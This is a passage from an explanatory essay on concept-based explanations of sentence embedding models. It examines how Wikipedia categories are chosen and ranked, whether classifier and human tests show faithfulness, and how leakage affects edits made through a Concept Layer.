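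If the threshold in the example were lowered to 0.005, "Museums" would also be chosen, although none of the four texts is about a museum. Perhaps the model places museums slightly closer to restaurants because people visit both. Variance measures how much a concept's scores differ between texts, and they can differ for reasons unrelated to the texts' subjects. A similar effect may explain why the concepts chosen for a set of Yelp reviews include "Chocolate museums" and "Potato museums". Both involve food, so a restaurant review would probably be closer to them than a review of a garage would be.

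Variance also favours concepts that divide the corpus into large groups. If a share *p* of the texts all have the same score for a concept and the rest score *d* lower, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². For "Food and drink", *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.6, which gives 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, as in the table. If only one text in a hundred were about food, the same gap would give a variance of about 0.004, lower than even that of "Museums".

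This could matter for DBpedia, one of Bidusa and Markovitch's data sets, which contains descriptions of things in 14 equally common classes, such as animals, films and athletes. A concept that matches just one class has a *p* of 1/14, so it needs a gap nearly twice as large to reach the same variance as a concept that splits the data in half.

The list of 100 concepts that Bidusa and Markovitch print for DBpedia includes "Turkish ministerial offices" but nothing for animals, plants, films, albums, athletes or vehicles. The formula may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the search can reach a category only through one of its parents, and the list contains neither "Entertainment" nor "Sports". With these concepts, the best available match for a description of a frog might be "Landscape ecology". Their classifier was about as accurate after they inserted a Concept Layer,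 which passes the classifier's vectors through a concept space, so the gap did not show up in the accuracy results.

The selected categories also depend on the concepts from which the search starts. AG News contains news stories in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its list of concepts includes "World", "Sports", "Business", "Science" and "Technology", mostly followed by related subcategories, which suggests that the search started from the class names. Starting there makes it likely that a sports story will have a relevant concept, but the explanation may then do little more than repeat the classifier's answer. The lists for Yelp and DBpedia include "Main topic classifications", the root of the graph, so those searches probably started there. The algorithm never drops a parent, which would explain why the root is still in the set.

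### Which method suits which purpose

In the example with restaurants and football, selective refinement would expand "Culture" first if all three categories were in its set, because "Culture" has the highest average. "Culture" has no variance, so the variance-guided search would use it only to reach "Food and drink". Selective refinement is better for describing what the texts in a collection have in common, and the variance-guided search is better for finding how they differ. For example, in a collection of medical articles, "Health" might have a high average but almost no variance.

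A concept can have a high average without being relevant, though, because its vector may be fairly close to nearly every text. "Mass media" ranked first among the depth-1 categories for the virus sentence. If it also ranked first for other sentences from news articles, selective refinement would expand it before "Health" and fill the set with kinds of media. Using variance avoids this particular problem, since adding the same amount to all of a concept's scores doesn't change their variance.

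Selective refinement and the variance-guided search can both miss useful subcategories of an uninformative category. Selective refinement reaches subcategories only if it expands their parent, and the variance-guided search stops at a category whose own gain is too small. Taking every category at one depth avoids this problem but includes hundreds of categories unrelated to the texts.

### Comparing models with different concept sets

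Selective refinement and the variance-guided search both rely on similarities computed by the model being explained. Two models given the same sample can therefore produce different concept sets, which makes their explanations hard to compare.

Suppose model A puts the sample closest to "Health", so selective refinement adds "Infectious diseases" to its set. Model B puts the sample closest to "Mass media", so its set gets "Newspapers" instead. For a new sentence about flu, A's top category is "Infectious diseases" and B's is "Health". B might also have ranked "Infectious diseases" first if the category had been in its set, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that B has a vaguer representation of the sentence.

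Simhi and Markovitch avoid this in their main comparison by using the same 3,467 categories, those at depth 3, for every model. They also show the categories that three models rank highest in concept sets tailored to the text. Those lists are useful for seeing what each model can express with suitable concepts. But if a category appears in only one model's list, readers need to check that it was available to both models before drawing conclusions about them.

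One remedy is to select a set of concepts with each model, combine the sets, and have every model rank the combined set. In the example, both models would then rank both "Infectious diseases" and "Newspapers". The difference between the original sets is also worth reporting separately, since it shows which subjects each model placed closest to the sample.

The choice of sample needs a similar check. If two random halves of the sample produce very different sets of categories, a category may be missing from the list only because of which texts were used. Testing the concepts on texts that weren't used to choose them would also be sensible.

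Another option is to let people choose. Wikipedia's editors keep lists of "vital articles", the subjects they think most deserve a good article, and the statistics page gives target sizes of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000. These lists contain articles rather than categories, but the titles could serve as concepts in the same way, and the selection wouldn't depend on a language model's similarities. However, a list of 1,000 subjects covering all of human knowledge can include only a few from any one field, so a user with a collection of medical articles would still need a way to add more specific medical concepts.

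## Do the category lists show what the model represents?

Given a concept set, CES can produce a list of categories for any text. The list may be easy to read but misdescribe how the model represents the text. This is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a text's vector should mean, so Simhi and Markovitch tested CES indirectly, first with classifiers and then with people.

### Classifiers trained on category scores

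Simhi and Markovitch also used the classifier tests to compare bare category names with longer texts. Each of the seven collections supplied at most 10,000 texts. One classifier used the model's original 768 numbers, and the other used 768 category scores.

Two classifiers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are few classes to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
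```

The two classifiers agreed on 87% of the stories in AG News, which has four classes. Chance agreement is about 25%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Simhi and Markovitch ran the comparison with two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which applies at most five tests in a row. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new text using the labels of the five training texts with the most similar vectors.

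| Collection | Kappa, forests | Forest accuracy, original → categories | Kappa, neighbours | Neighbour accuracy, original → categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.58 | 68.0 → 56.4 | 0.81 | 86.9 → 78.9 |
| Ohsumed | 0.58 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 0.73 | 72.4 → 65.2 |
| Yahoo | 0.59 | 61.5 → 57.9 | 0.73 | 69.2 → 65.2 |
| R8 | 0.76 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 0.87 | 93.6 → 89.4 |
| AG News | 0.83 | 85.7 → 84.9 | 0.90 | 89.7 → 87.9 |
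| DBpedia | 0.84 | 88.4 → 87.0 | 0.92 | 94.0 → 94.1 |
| BBC News | 0.95 | 97.0 → 95.8 | 0.97 | 97.7 → 97.1 |

The category scores work almost as well as the original numbers on broad news topics. They do worst on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, where the forest's accuracy falls by 11.6 points.

Part of that loss may come from the way forests work. Each question in a tree is about a single number, such as whether the score for "Viruses" is above 0.4. Replacing the 768 numbers with 768 different ones changes the questions available to a tree, even if the new numbers contain the same information. Training a forest also involves some randomness, so two forests trained on the same original vectors would sometimes disagree. Simhi and Markovitch do not report how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the categories.

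Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare whole vectors, had higher agreement on every collection, but accuracy still fell by 8.0 points on 20 Newsgroups and by 7.2 on Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts. Both collections include some closely related classes. The category scores may separate broad subjects but blur the finer distinctions within them. Keeping or dropping parent categories after expanding them changed the forests' agreement by at most 0.02.

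Simhi and Markovitch also ran a test that needed no training. They took 1,000 sets of three sentences, each set from a single Wikipedia article, with two sentences from the same section and the third from a different one. The task was to use vector similarity to pick which of the other two sentences came from the same section as the first. Accuracy was 72.6% with the original vectors and 69.2% with vectors of similarities to the 3,467 depth-3 categories. The two methods agreed on 82% of the sets (kappa 0.64).

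Here the category vectors have more than four times as many numbers as the originals, so they have probably lost no information. The two methods still disagreed on 180 sets. Converting vectors to category scores changes the angles between them, so two texts can be closer together in one space than in the other.

### Why meaningless names could pass the same tests

Simhi and Markovitch point out a serious problem with their own classifier tests. Suppose we label each of the model's 768 original dimensions with a random English word. A classifier trained on the relabelled dimensions would agree perfectly with one trained on the originals, because the numbers are the same. People could also read the words easily, but they would learn nothing about the model from them.

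CES doesn't choose its names at random, of course. But a classifier receives only the scores, so the tests would have come out the same if the names had been random. With enough categories, the scores determine the text's vector, and the names play no part in recovering it. The toy sentence about flu, for example, scored 0.96 for "Infectious diseases", 0.48 for "Schools" and 0 for "Volcanoes". If we know the three concept vectors but not the sentence's own vector (x, y, z), we can write:

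```
0.8x + 0.6y        = 0.96
       0.6y + 0.8z = 0.48
                 z = 0
```

The last line gives z = 0, so the second gives y = 0.8 and the first gives x = 0.6. The sentence's vector is therefore (0.6, 0.8, 0). The calculation doesn't use the categories' names, so renaming the categories without changing their vectors would give the same answer.

In general, the scores are *s* = *Mv*, where *v* is the normalised text vector and the rows of *M* are the concept vectors. If those rows span the whole space, then

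```
v = M⁺s,  where M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ
```

*M*⁺ is called the pseudo-inverse of *M*. A linear classifier, which decides from a weighted sum, can therefore do exactly as well with the scores as with the original vectors. If its weights for *v* were *w*, it can use *w*ᵀ*M*⁺ as its weights for *s* and get the same sums. Forests and nearest neighbours aren't linear, which is why their agreement was below 1. The shortfall measures how much replacing the vectors with scores affects a particular kind of classifier, so it can't show whether the category names are right.

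Fewer categories than dimensions may also be enough to recover the vectors. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that first score an image for a set of named concepts and then decide from those scores alone. They note that a network's vectors often occupy only a small part of the available space. If the vectors all lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions, *m* random directions will almost certainly be enough to recover them exactly.

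They then tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added random directions, accuracy rose towards that of the unrestricted classifier. Sets of properly named concepts did about as well as equally large sets of random directions. Yan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

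The same is probably true of text. Bidusa and Markovitch passed the 384-dimensional vectors of a small sentence model through 100 categories and then retrained the later layers. Classifiers built on the altered models agreed with the original on 93% to 99% of texts, so sorting these texts evidently doesn't require all 384 dimensions. As evidence for the category names, the agreement has the same weakness as the earlier tests.

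### The same calculation with newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated CES on newer embedding models. The closest work is *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025), which applies a related method to several models, including ModernBERT and AngIE. The method describes a text by its cosine similarity to a few hundred other texts, called anchors, instead of to category names. It draws the anchors from 6.8 million sentences, choosing ones that lie far apart.

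With AngIE and 500 anchors, the similarity scores had a correlation of 82.8 with people's ratings (100 is perfect), compared with 85.9 for AngIE's own 1,024-dimensional vectors. Search results worsened more, falling from 56.2 to 46.7 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Both results resemble Simhi and Markovitch's finding that broad similarity is preserved while finer distinctions are partly lost.

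Wang and colleagues also tried picking the anchors at random. Random anchors worked less well in small numbers but did as well once there were about 800. Useful features therefore don't need sensible names, or any names. One of the anchors is the title of an engineering paper about a kind of slot antenna. It separates texts about antennas from texts about language technology well, but few readers would want it as a label for a dimension.

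### What people could tell from three categories

Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the names themselves carry information by hiding the scores. They used the four of the seven collections whose classes have meaningful names, and took two random classes from each. They trained a random forest on the original vectors of 20% of the texts and used it to classify the rest. From those, they chose 10 texts it had classified correctly and 10 it had misclassified. They found only seven errors in Ohsumed, so that test had 17 texts.

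Three graduate students then classified the same texts without seeing them. For each text, they saw the names of three categories and chose between the two classes, and the majority choice counted as their answer. Simhi and Markovitch compared these answers with the forest's and with those of a simpler classifier, which averages the vectors of each class and picks the class whose average is closer to the text's vector.

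| Collection | Texts | Agreement with forest | Agreement with class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BBC News | 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Yahoo | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Ohsumed | 17 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Random words would fail this test, because the students could only guess from three names unrelated to the text, and they would agree with the forest about half the time.

Including texts that the forest had got wrong was a clever part of the design. If a list described a text accurately but reflected nothing about the model, students who relied on it would usually pick the true class. They would then agree with the forest on the 10 texts it got right and disagree on the other 10, for an agreement of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. On AG News, the students agreed with the forest on 17 of the 20 texts, so they made the same mistake as the forest on at least seven of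 its 10 errors. The lists seem to have reflected whatever misled the forest.

Another possible explanation is that some texts are themselves misleading. A story that an editor filed under business might be mostly about software, so a person who read the whole story could make the same mistake as the forest. To test this, a second group of students would need to classify the texts after reading them in full. If they agreed with the forest as often as the first group did, the lists would reflect how the text looks to anyone rather than something peculiar to the model.

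The small number of texts is a bigger limitation. Yahoo's 13 matches out of 20 could easily be luck, since people who guessed would do at least that well about 13% of the time. So could Ohsumed's 11 out of 17, which guessing would equal or beat about 17% of the time. A rater who always picked the true class would have had 10 matches on Ohsumed, one fewer than the students. The results for AG News and BBC News are much harder to explain by luck, and so is the total of 57 matches out of 77. But with only 20 texts, the true rate of agreement on AG News could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.97.

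The figures for the simpler classifier need more caution because the balance of right and wrong answers was probably set for the forest alone. If the simpler classifier was right about most of the 20 texts, an accurate description of each text would have been enough to agree with it.

The students also saw filtered lists, unlike an ordinary user of CES. Simhi and Markovitch first used feature selection to keep the top 20% of the categories, roughly 154 of 768, and then showed the three closest of those. Feature selection usually keeps the features that best distinguish the classes, so it would probably have removed a category like "Mass media", which might be close to every news story. This filtering makes the task easier than interpreting a raw list, and so does having only two classes. One roughly right category out of three is enough to choose between sport and business. The test therefore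 can't show whether readers would notice a finer error, such as "Viral marketing" in a list about a virus.

### Naming each dimension instead

Simhi and Markovitch repeated the test with three sentence models in place of the students. Each model turned the three category names and the names of the two classes into vectors, and picked the class more similar to the categories. This made it easy to compare CES with an approach that gives each of the model's original dimensions its own name.

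They named the dimensions in three ways. The first used 10,000 common English words. The model turned each word into a vector, and they named each dimension after the word with the highest value in that dimension, using no word twice. The second did the same with the 3,467 depth-3 categories. The third used the same tailored set of categories as CES. They then described each text by the names of the dimensions in which it had the highest values.

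Agreement with the forest averaged 0.75 for CES and between 0.54 and 0.57 for the three ways of naming dimensions, across the four collections and the three models acting as raters. Counting both the forest and the simpler classifier, CES did best in 22 of 24 comparisons, and both exceptions were on AG News.

The version that used CES's own categories has the same sensible names, but each one belongs to a dimension instead of to a point in the space, and agreement is only a little better than guessing. So a list of plausible categories isn't enough to pass the test. This version is the closest the paper comes to testing shuffled names. A true shuffle would keep the scores the same and swap the names among the categories, and agreement should then fall to about 0.5.

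One of the three raters was the model that CES was explaining, which could have inflated CES's result. If that model places "Viral marketing" near disease, it may make the same error when it produces the list and when it interprets it. This rater's average was slightly higher than those of the other two (0.78 against 0.74), but CES also won clearly with the independent raters.

None of these comparisons tests whether Wikipedia's categories are better than other names. Simhi and Markovitch used the 10,000 common words only to label dimensions. They didn't try describing a text by the three words whose vectors are closest to its own, as CES does with categories. For a sentence about flu, those words might be "virus", "infection" and "clinic", which would probably serve a student just as well as categories would.

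### Randomised controls

Since 2025, several groups have used random or shuffled concepts to check whether a test of explanations can detect a bad explanation. Most of this work is on images, where it is easier to know which concepts are present.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. In one experiment, the network learned its concepts from abstract patterns that looked quite unlike the shapes. A classifier trained on the concept scores was right every time. When they replaced it with a fixed classifier that applied the correct rule, for example that something red, striped and square belongs to the class of red striped squares, accuracy fell to 21%. In another experiment, where an object detector supplied the concept labels, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 100% to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing.

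The trained classifier had learned to compensate for scores that didn't match their category names. The fixed classifier couldn't do this because it relied on the names being accurate. People reading a list of categories also rely on the names, since they have no chance to learn that "Teapots" really means disease. The small test with students is therefore better evidence for CES than the seven large classifier comparisons.

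*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two similar checks. In one, the experimenters shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the classifier. If it still does well, the concept scores must carry information that the labels don't contain. In the other, they replace the network's concept scores with the correct values. This should raise accuracy, and it did for three of the four kinds of model. For the fourth, which learns its concepts without hand-made labels, accuracy dropped sharply, so its classifier was relying on something other than the concepts.

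One way to limit the problem is to restrict how many concepts a decision may use. De Santis and colleagues compare models at equal numbers of contributing concepts, which makes it harder to reconstruct the original vector from hundreds of scores. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the concepts in a tree, so each step of a decision can use only the few concepts at one branching point. With random concepts, this design reached only 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in 10 classes, while an ordinary design with the same number of concepts did better. Lower accuracy is better in this test because random concepts should be useless.

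Measures of faithfulness can fail in the same way. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, compared a perfect explanation of a network's last layer with versions in which they randomised the importance of each concept, and then the concepts themselves. One earlier measure trains a small network to rebuild the original vector from the explanation. It matched the model's answers 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time with the completely random one. Another measure, which also rebuilds the vector, gave a perfect score even when the importances were random.

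Kumar and Ahuja object to rebuilding the vector at all, because no reader could do this mentally. Their own measure only adds up the concept scores, each multiplied by its stated importance, and its results got worse with each round of randomisation. By this standard, the classifier tests of CES give too much credit, because a forest classifier can use all 768 scores while a reader sees only three names.

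Untrained models make another good control. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that versions with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes better measures, which drop steeply for untrained or random features.

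Running CES on a sentence model with random weights would be an easy test. Texts that share words might have similar vectors even in an untrained model, because they share some inputs. If the untrained model also ranked "Viruses" first for a sentence containing "virus", that part of the list would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### Describing the text or describing the model

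A category list can fit a text perfectly without showing anything about the model. Syed and colleagues' program, for example, found fitting categories for many documents without using a language model.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a more ambitious kind of explanation, in which one language model describes another's internal activity in ordinary sentences. A common test gives the model being described a phrase like "United States" and checks whether the other model can name the currency from that activity. With one model, the better of two methods was right 64% of the time, but the same model was also right 64% of the time when given the phrase itself and no access to internal activity.

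Li and colleagues then trained the describing model, but not the model it described, on facts about invented people. The descriptions still contained the right answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Those answers can't have come from the model being described.

CES has less room for this kind of error because every score comes from the model under study. Its human readers can still fill gaps with their own knowledge, as when someone sees "Saints" in a list for a football club and thinks of a team. More importantly, the tests need texts for which a description of the text would differ from a description of the model. The forest's errors help with this to some extent. Comparing several models on the same text is a more direct test, because a description of the text alone would be the same for all of them.

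### Three models and two ambiguous names

Simhi and Markovitch compared their main model with two others, SBERT and ST5, using the 3,467 depth-3 categories for each. All three models date from 2019 to 2022 and are long out of date, so the lists are of interest for what they show about the method. Each input was a name with two associations. "FC Barcelona" is a football club whose name includes that of a city, and the "Manhattan Project" was the American programme to build an atomic bomb, named after part of New York.

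| Text | Model | Closest categories | Similarity to two test phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona | SBERT | Government of Spain; Spanish people; Catalan culture | Miami Dolphins 0.42; politics in Spain 0.57 |
| FC Barcelona | Main model | Teams; Sport by city; Saints | Miami Dolphins 0.40; politics in Spain 0.30 |
| FC Barcelona | ST5 | Team sports; Sports teams; People in sports by organization | Miami Dolphins 0.79; politics in Spain 0.75 |
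| Manhattan Project | SBERT | City-states; New York City nightlife; Theatre by city | Nuclear bomb 0.49; New York 0.74 |
| Manhattan Project | Main model | Military projects; New York City nightlife; Space programs | Nuclear bomb 0.36; New York 0.34 |
| Manhattan Project | ST5 | Nuclear technology; Nuclear power; Nuclear energy | Nuclear bomb 0.84; New York 0.79 |

SBERT's lists are about places, ST5's are about sport and nuclear technology, and the main model's list for the Manhattan Project is a mixture. A search engine built on SBERT might return articles about Broadway for a search on the Manhattan Project, and someone reading SBERT's list could foresee this without running the search.

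The last column shows Simhi and Markovitch's check on the lists. For each text, they chose two phrases, one for each side of its meaning, and measured which was closer to the text in the original space. The results fit the lists in all six cases. For "Manhattan Project", the main model's two similarities are almost equal, as one would expect from its mixed list.

The check isn't fully independent of CES, because both measure the cosine between two vectors from the same model. It does show that the pattern extends beyond the names of a few categories. However, "Miami Dolphins" and "politics in Spain" differ in both country and subject, so SBERT might score the second higher because of either one. Adding "Real Madrid" and "politics in Florida" would separate the two explanations. Similarities should also be compared only within a model. ST5's similarities for both phrases are above 0.7, but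 that doesn't mean it connects FC Barcelona with Spanish politics more strongly than SBERT does.

The three models also differed on one of the sentences from CNN, "The bias in these AI systems presents a serious issue". For ST5 and the main model, the closest categories were mostly about artificial intelligence. For SBERT, all five were about conflict, prejudice or corruption, starting with "Conflicts" and ending with "Anti-Islam sentiment". Here each model had its own tailored concept set, so some of the difference may come from which categories were available.

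### Following "Government" through the layers

A language model processes a text in layers, each of which produces new vectors. Simhi and Markovitch suggest using CES to follow how the vectors change, much as the earlier logit lens method turns the vectors inside a model into the words it would predict at that point. They tried this on BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), with the single word "Government" as the text. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) and ranked the 3,467 depth-3 categories by similarity to the average. They then plotted the ranks of six categories, the top three at the first layer and the top three at the last.

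In BERT, "Transport", "Medicine" and "Corruption" ranked low at first but later became the top three. GPT-2 showed a similar change with different categories. Simhi and Markovitch say this gives a clear picture of how the representation develops and could help with debugging.

The result is hard to interpret because one could find an explanation for almost any three categories. Here, one could say that BERT moves from the word itself to what governments do, since governments run transport and health services and some are corrupt. But "Transport" and "Medicine" might rank highly at BERT's last layer for any short text. Running the same test on "Volcano" or "Violin" would show whether they do. The plot also shows only ranks, so a category can rise because others have fallen, without moving any closer to the text.

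More fundamentally, CES relies on cosine similarity to reflect meaning. The sentence models in the other experiments were trained to make it do so, but BERT was not. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the similarities between BERT's vectors had an average correlation of 54.8 with people's ratings, slightly below the 56.2 they got by counting the words in each text. If similarity in BERT's space is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing, the category closest to "Government" may also be a poor guide to what BERT represents.

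## Can categories be built into a model and used to change its output?

CES runs alongside a model without affecting it. If we deleted "Economy" from the concept set, the lists of closest categories would change but the model's answers would stay the same. Bidusa and Markovitch wanted categories that a person could also use to control a model, so their Concept Layer makes the category scores part of the model's computation. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on the scores, so changing one can change the answer.

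### Rebuilding a vector from its scores

To insert a Concept Layer, one cuts the model in two. Call the earlier layers *f*₁ and the later ones *f*₂, so that the original model turns a text *t* into *f*₂(*f*₁(*t*)). With the Concept Layer in between, the calculation has four steps:

1. *f*₁ turns the text into a vector, *v*.
2. The Concept Layer multiplies *v* by the matrix of normalised concept vectors, which gives a score for each category: *s* = *Mv*.
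3. It rebuilds a vector from the scores alone: *v*′ = *M*⁺*s*.
4. *f*₂ receives *v*′ instead of *v* and computes the output.

The earlier formula for the pseudo-inverse *M*⁺ works only if the concept vectors span the whole space, and 100 categories can't span 384 dimensions. As long as no concept vector is a combination of the others, the formula for a smaller set is

```
M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹
```

and *v*′ is then the closest vector to *v* that one can make by adding up multiples of the concept vectors.

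If "Volcanoes" is removed from the concept set in the toy example about flu, the sentence's vector, (0.6, 0.8, 0), still scores 0.96 for "Infectious diseases" and 0.48 for "Schools", but the Concept Layer rebuilds it as roughly (0.72, 0.64, 0.12). A text with the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) has the same two scores, so the layer rebuilds it as the same vector. The two texts can't be distinguished in the rest of the model.

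With 100 categories and 384 dimensions, texts can differ in at least 284 independent directions without affecting the output. If there were 384 independent categories, *v*′ would equal *v*, and the model's output would be the same as before unless someone edited a score.

The later layers learned to work with the original vectors, so Bidusa and Markovitch retrain those layers on the rebuilt vectors to imitate the original model's output, a step they call "welding". Welding needs no labeled texts because the original model's output is the target. By contrast, a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts and then uses them to make its decision, usually needs training examples labeled with the concepts they contain.

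The earlier layers stay frozen so that their output still matches the stored concept vectors. Recomputing the vectors after every training step would let training move the "Museums" vector to wherever it was most useful for imitating the original output. The score labeled "Museums" might then have little to do with museums.

### How much accuracy is lost

Bidusa and Markovitch tested the method on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence model, using AG News, DBpedia and a set of Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The 93% to 99% agreement mentioned earlier came from new classifiers trained on the altered model's output. These classifiers were about as accurate as those trained on the original model's output.

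A new classifier can adapt to changes in the model's output, though. In a stricter test, Bidusa and Markovitch kept the classifier they had trained on the original model and gave it the altered model's output. On Yelp, accuracy fell from 90.78% to between 87.66% and 89.77%, depending on the version of the Concept Layer, which means 11% to 34% more mistakes. Anyone adding a Concept Layer to a working system would probably want to retrain the classifier as well.

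### Weakening "Economy"

A user can edit the model's behaviour by changing a score between steps 2 and 3. Bidusa and Markovitch demonstrate this by reducing the score for "Economy" on Yelp reviews. The model then changed its classification of some restaurant reviews that complained about prices from negative to positive. This might be useful to a restaurant guide that lists prices separately.

It's less clear what the edit does to other reviews, because the "Economy" score reflects how closely a review relates to money and not whether the reviewer is complaining. Here is an invented example in which the later layers simply add up evidence. A total above zero means a positive review, "Economy" counts against it, and the rest of the review contributes 0.30 in both cases:

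| Complaint | "Economy" score | Total before | Total after halving "Economy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup cost too much | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| The soup was cold | 0.32 | −0.02 | +0.14 |

Both reviews become positive, though only the first is about price. The second has a fairly high "Economy" score because a restaurant is a business, and it was already close to the dividing line.

Bidusa and Markovitch show three reviews whose class changed. They don't report how many reviews changed in total, how many of those had nothing to do with price, or how far they reduced the score. They leave a study with human users outside the paper's scope. These examples show that the edit can work, but almost any disturbance to the vectors would change the class of a few borderline reviews, and some of those would happen to mention money.

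One control would be to weaken an unrelated category enough to move the vectors as far as the price edit does. The price edit could also be tested on reviews that praise low prices. If it makes the model ignore price, the model should rate some of these reviews less positively. A third test would be to delete the sentence about price from each review and run the original model on the rest. Its answer should usually match the edited model's answer for the full review.

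The strength of the edit also matters. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered language models towards a concept at increasing strengths and classed the results as too weak, successful or excessive. The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased. The paper did not count a result as a success if the model already expressed the concept without steering. Testing "Economy" at a range of strengths would show whether any of them changes most complaints about price and leaves most other reviews alone.

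### What the scores can carry besides their names

CES can give "Economy" a high score even if the model makes no use of that similarity. Inserting a Concept Layer removes this uncertainty, because the later layers then receive only the category scores.

A model may still use a concept's score for something the concept's name doesn't mention. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. Suppose a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. We may be able to predict exactly how changing its value will affect the output, which is causal faithfulness, but the concept lacks semantic faithfulness because its label doesn't fully describe what we are changing.

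Researchers call this leakage, and it's common in concept bottleneck models. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it among their five main limitations, along with unpredictable interventions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that, when deciding whether a picture shows a man, encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This kind of leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy and may well raise it.

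Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to training, which requires each component to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing more. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. They propose penalizing any information in a component that can't be predicted from the concept itself.

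A Concept Layer has no such penalty, and I expect it to leak. Each score is a decimal number that depends on the whole vector, so a reviewer's tone or choice of words can shift all 100 scores slightly. Training the later layers to imitate the original model encourages them to use whichever shifts help. The Yelp classifier seems to do this, since it recognises favourable reviews fairly well from the scores of subjects like "Chocolate museums". Rounding every score to yes or no would remove much of the extra detail, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form of leakage also occurs when concepts take only the values 0 and 1.

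#### Measuring leakage

The standard measures use mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the amount that knowing *A* reduces one's uncertainty about *B*. Let *C* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the model's value for it, and *Y* the correct answer to the task. The concept leaks information about the task if

```
I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
```

The model's value for "young" is a better indicator of whether the person is a man than of whether the person is young. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

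*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four kinds of bottleneck model. Leakage about the task was 0.052 for the ordinary design and about twice that for two designs with richer concept representations. The fourth kind scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a model can get an excellent leakage score by ignoring them.

These measures are hard to apply to a Concept Layer because its scores have no true values. For example, no one can say whether the similarity between a restaurant review and "Economy" should be 0.3 or 0.4. Researchers could have people mark which reviews discuss money, then check whether the "Economy" score predicts a favourable review better than those marks do.

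Another test, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* takes from earlier work, needs no labels for individual texts. It keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and measures how much accuracy remains. For Yelp, one could build a Concept Layer entirely from categories like "Volcanoes" and "Algebra". If the model still separated good reviews from bad ones, the category names would be a poor guide to what information the scores contain.

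#### Whether leakage ruins an edit

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts don't cover everything the task requires. In an experiment on recognising bird species from photographs, the models had labels for only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, and its accuracy rose further when the experimenter corrected its named concepts.

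That second result depended on a training penalty for wrong answers the model gave after its concept values were replaced with the true ones. Without the penalty, corrections didn't help. The penalty also made the leaky model use its concepts much as the strict one did. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that mattered most for each species, compared with 2.0 without it.

This is a good argument against treating all leakage as a defect, but it offers limited reassurance about "Economy". The bird model kept its extra information in separate values, so correcting a named concept did not change it. In a Concept Layer, the extra information is in the same scores that the user edits, so halving "Economy" also halves whatever else that score carries. The later layers are also trained only to imitate the original model on unedited vectors, so their training does not determine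 how they should respond to an edit.

### Models that generate text

Bidusa and Markovitch left generative models to future work, and they don't appear to have published a follow-up. The closest thing to a generative Concept Layer is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and learned its concepts during its original training, instead of having them added afterwards. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the team assembled from the model's training texts, not from Wikipedia's categories.

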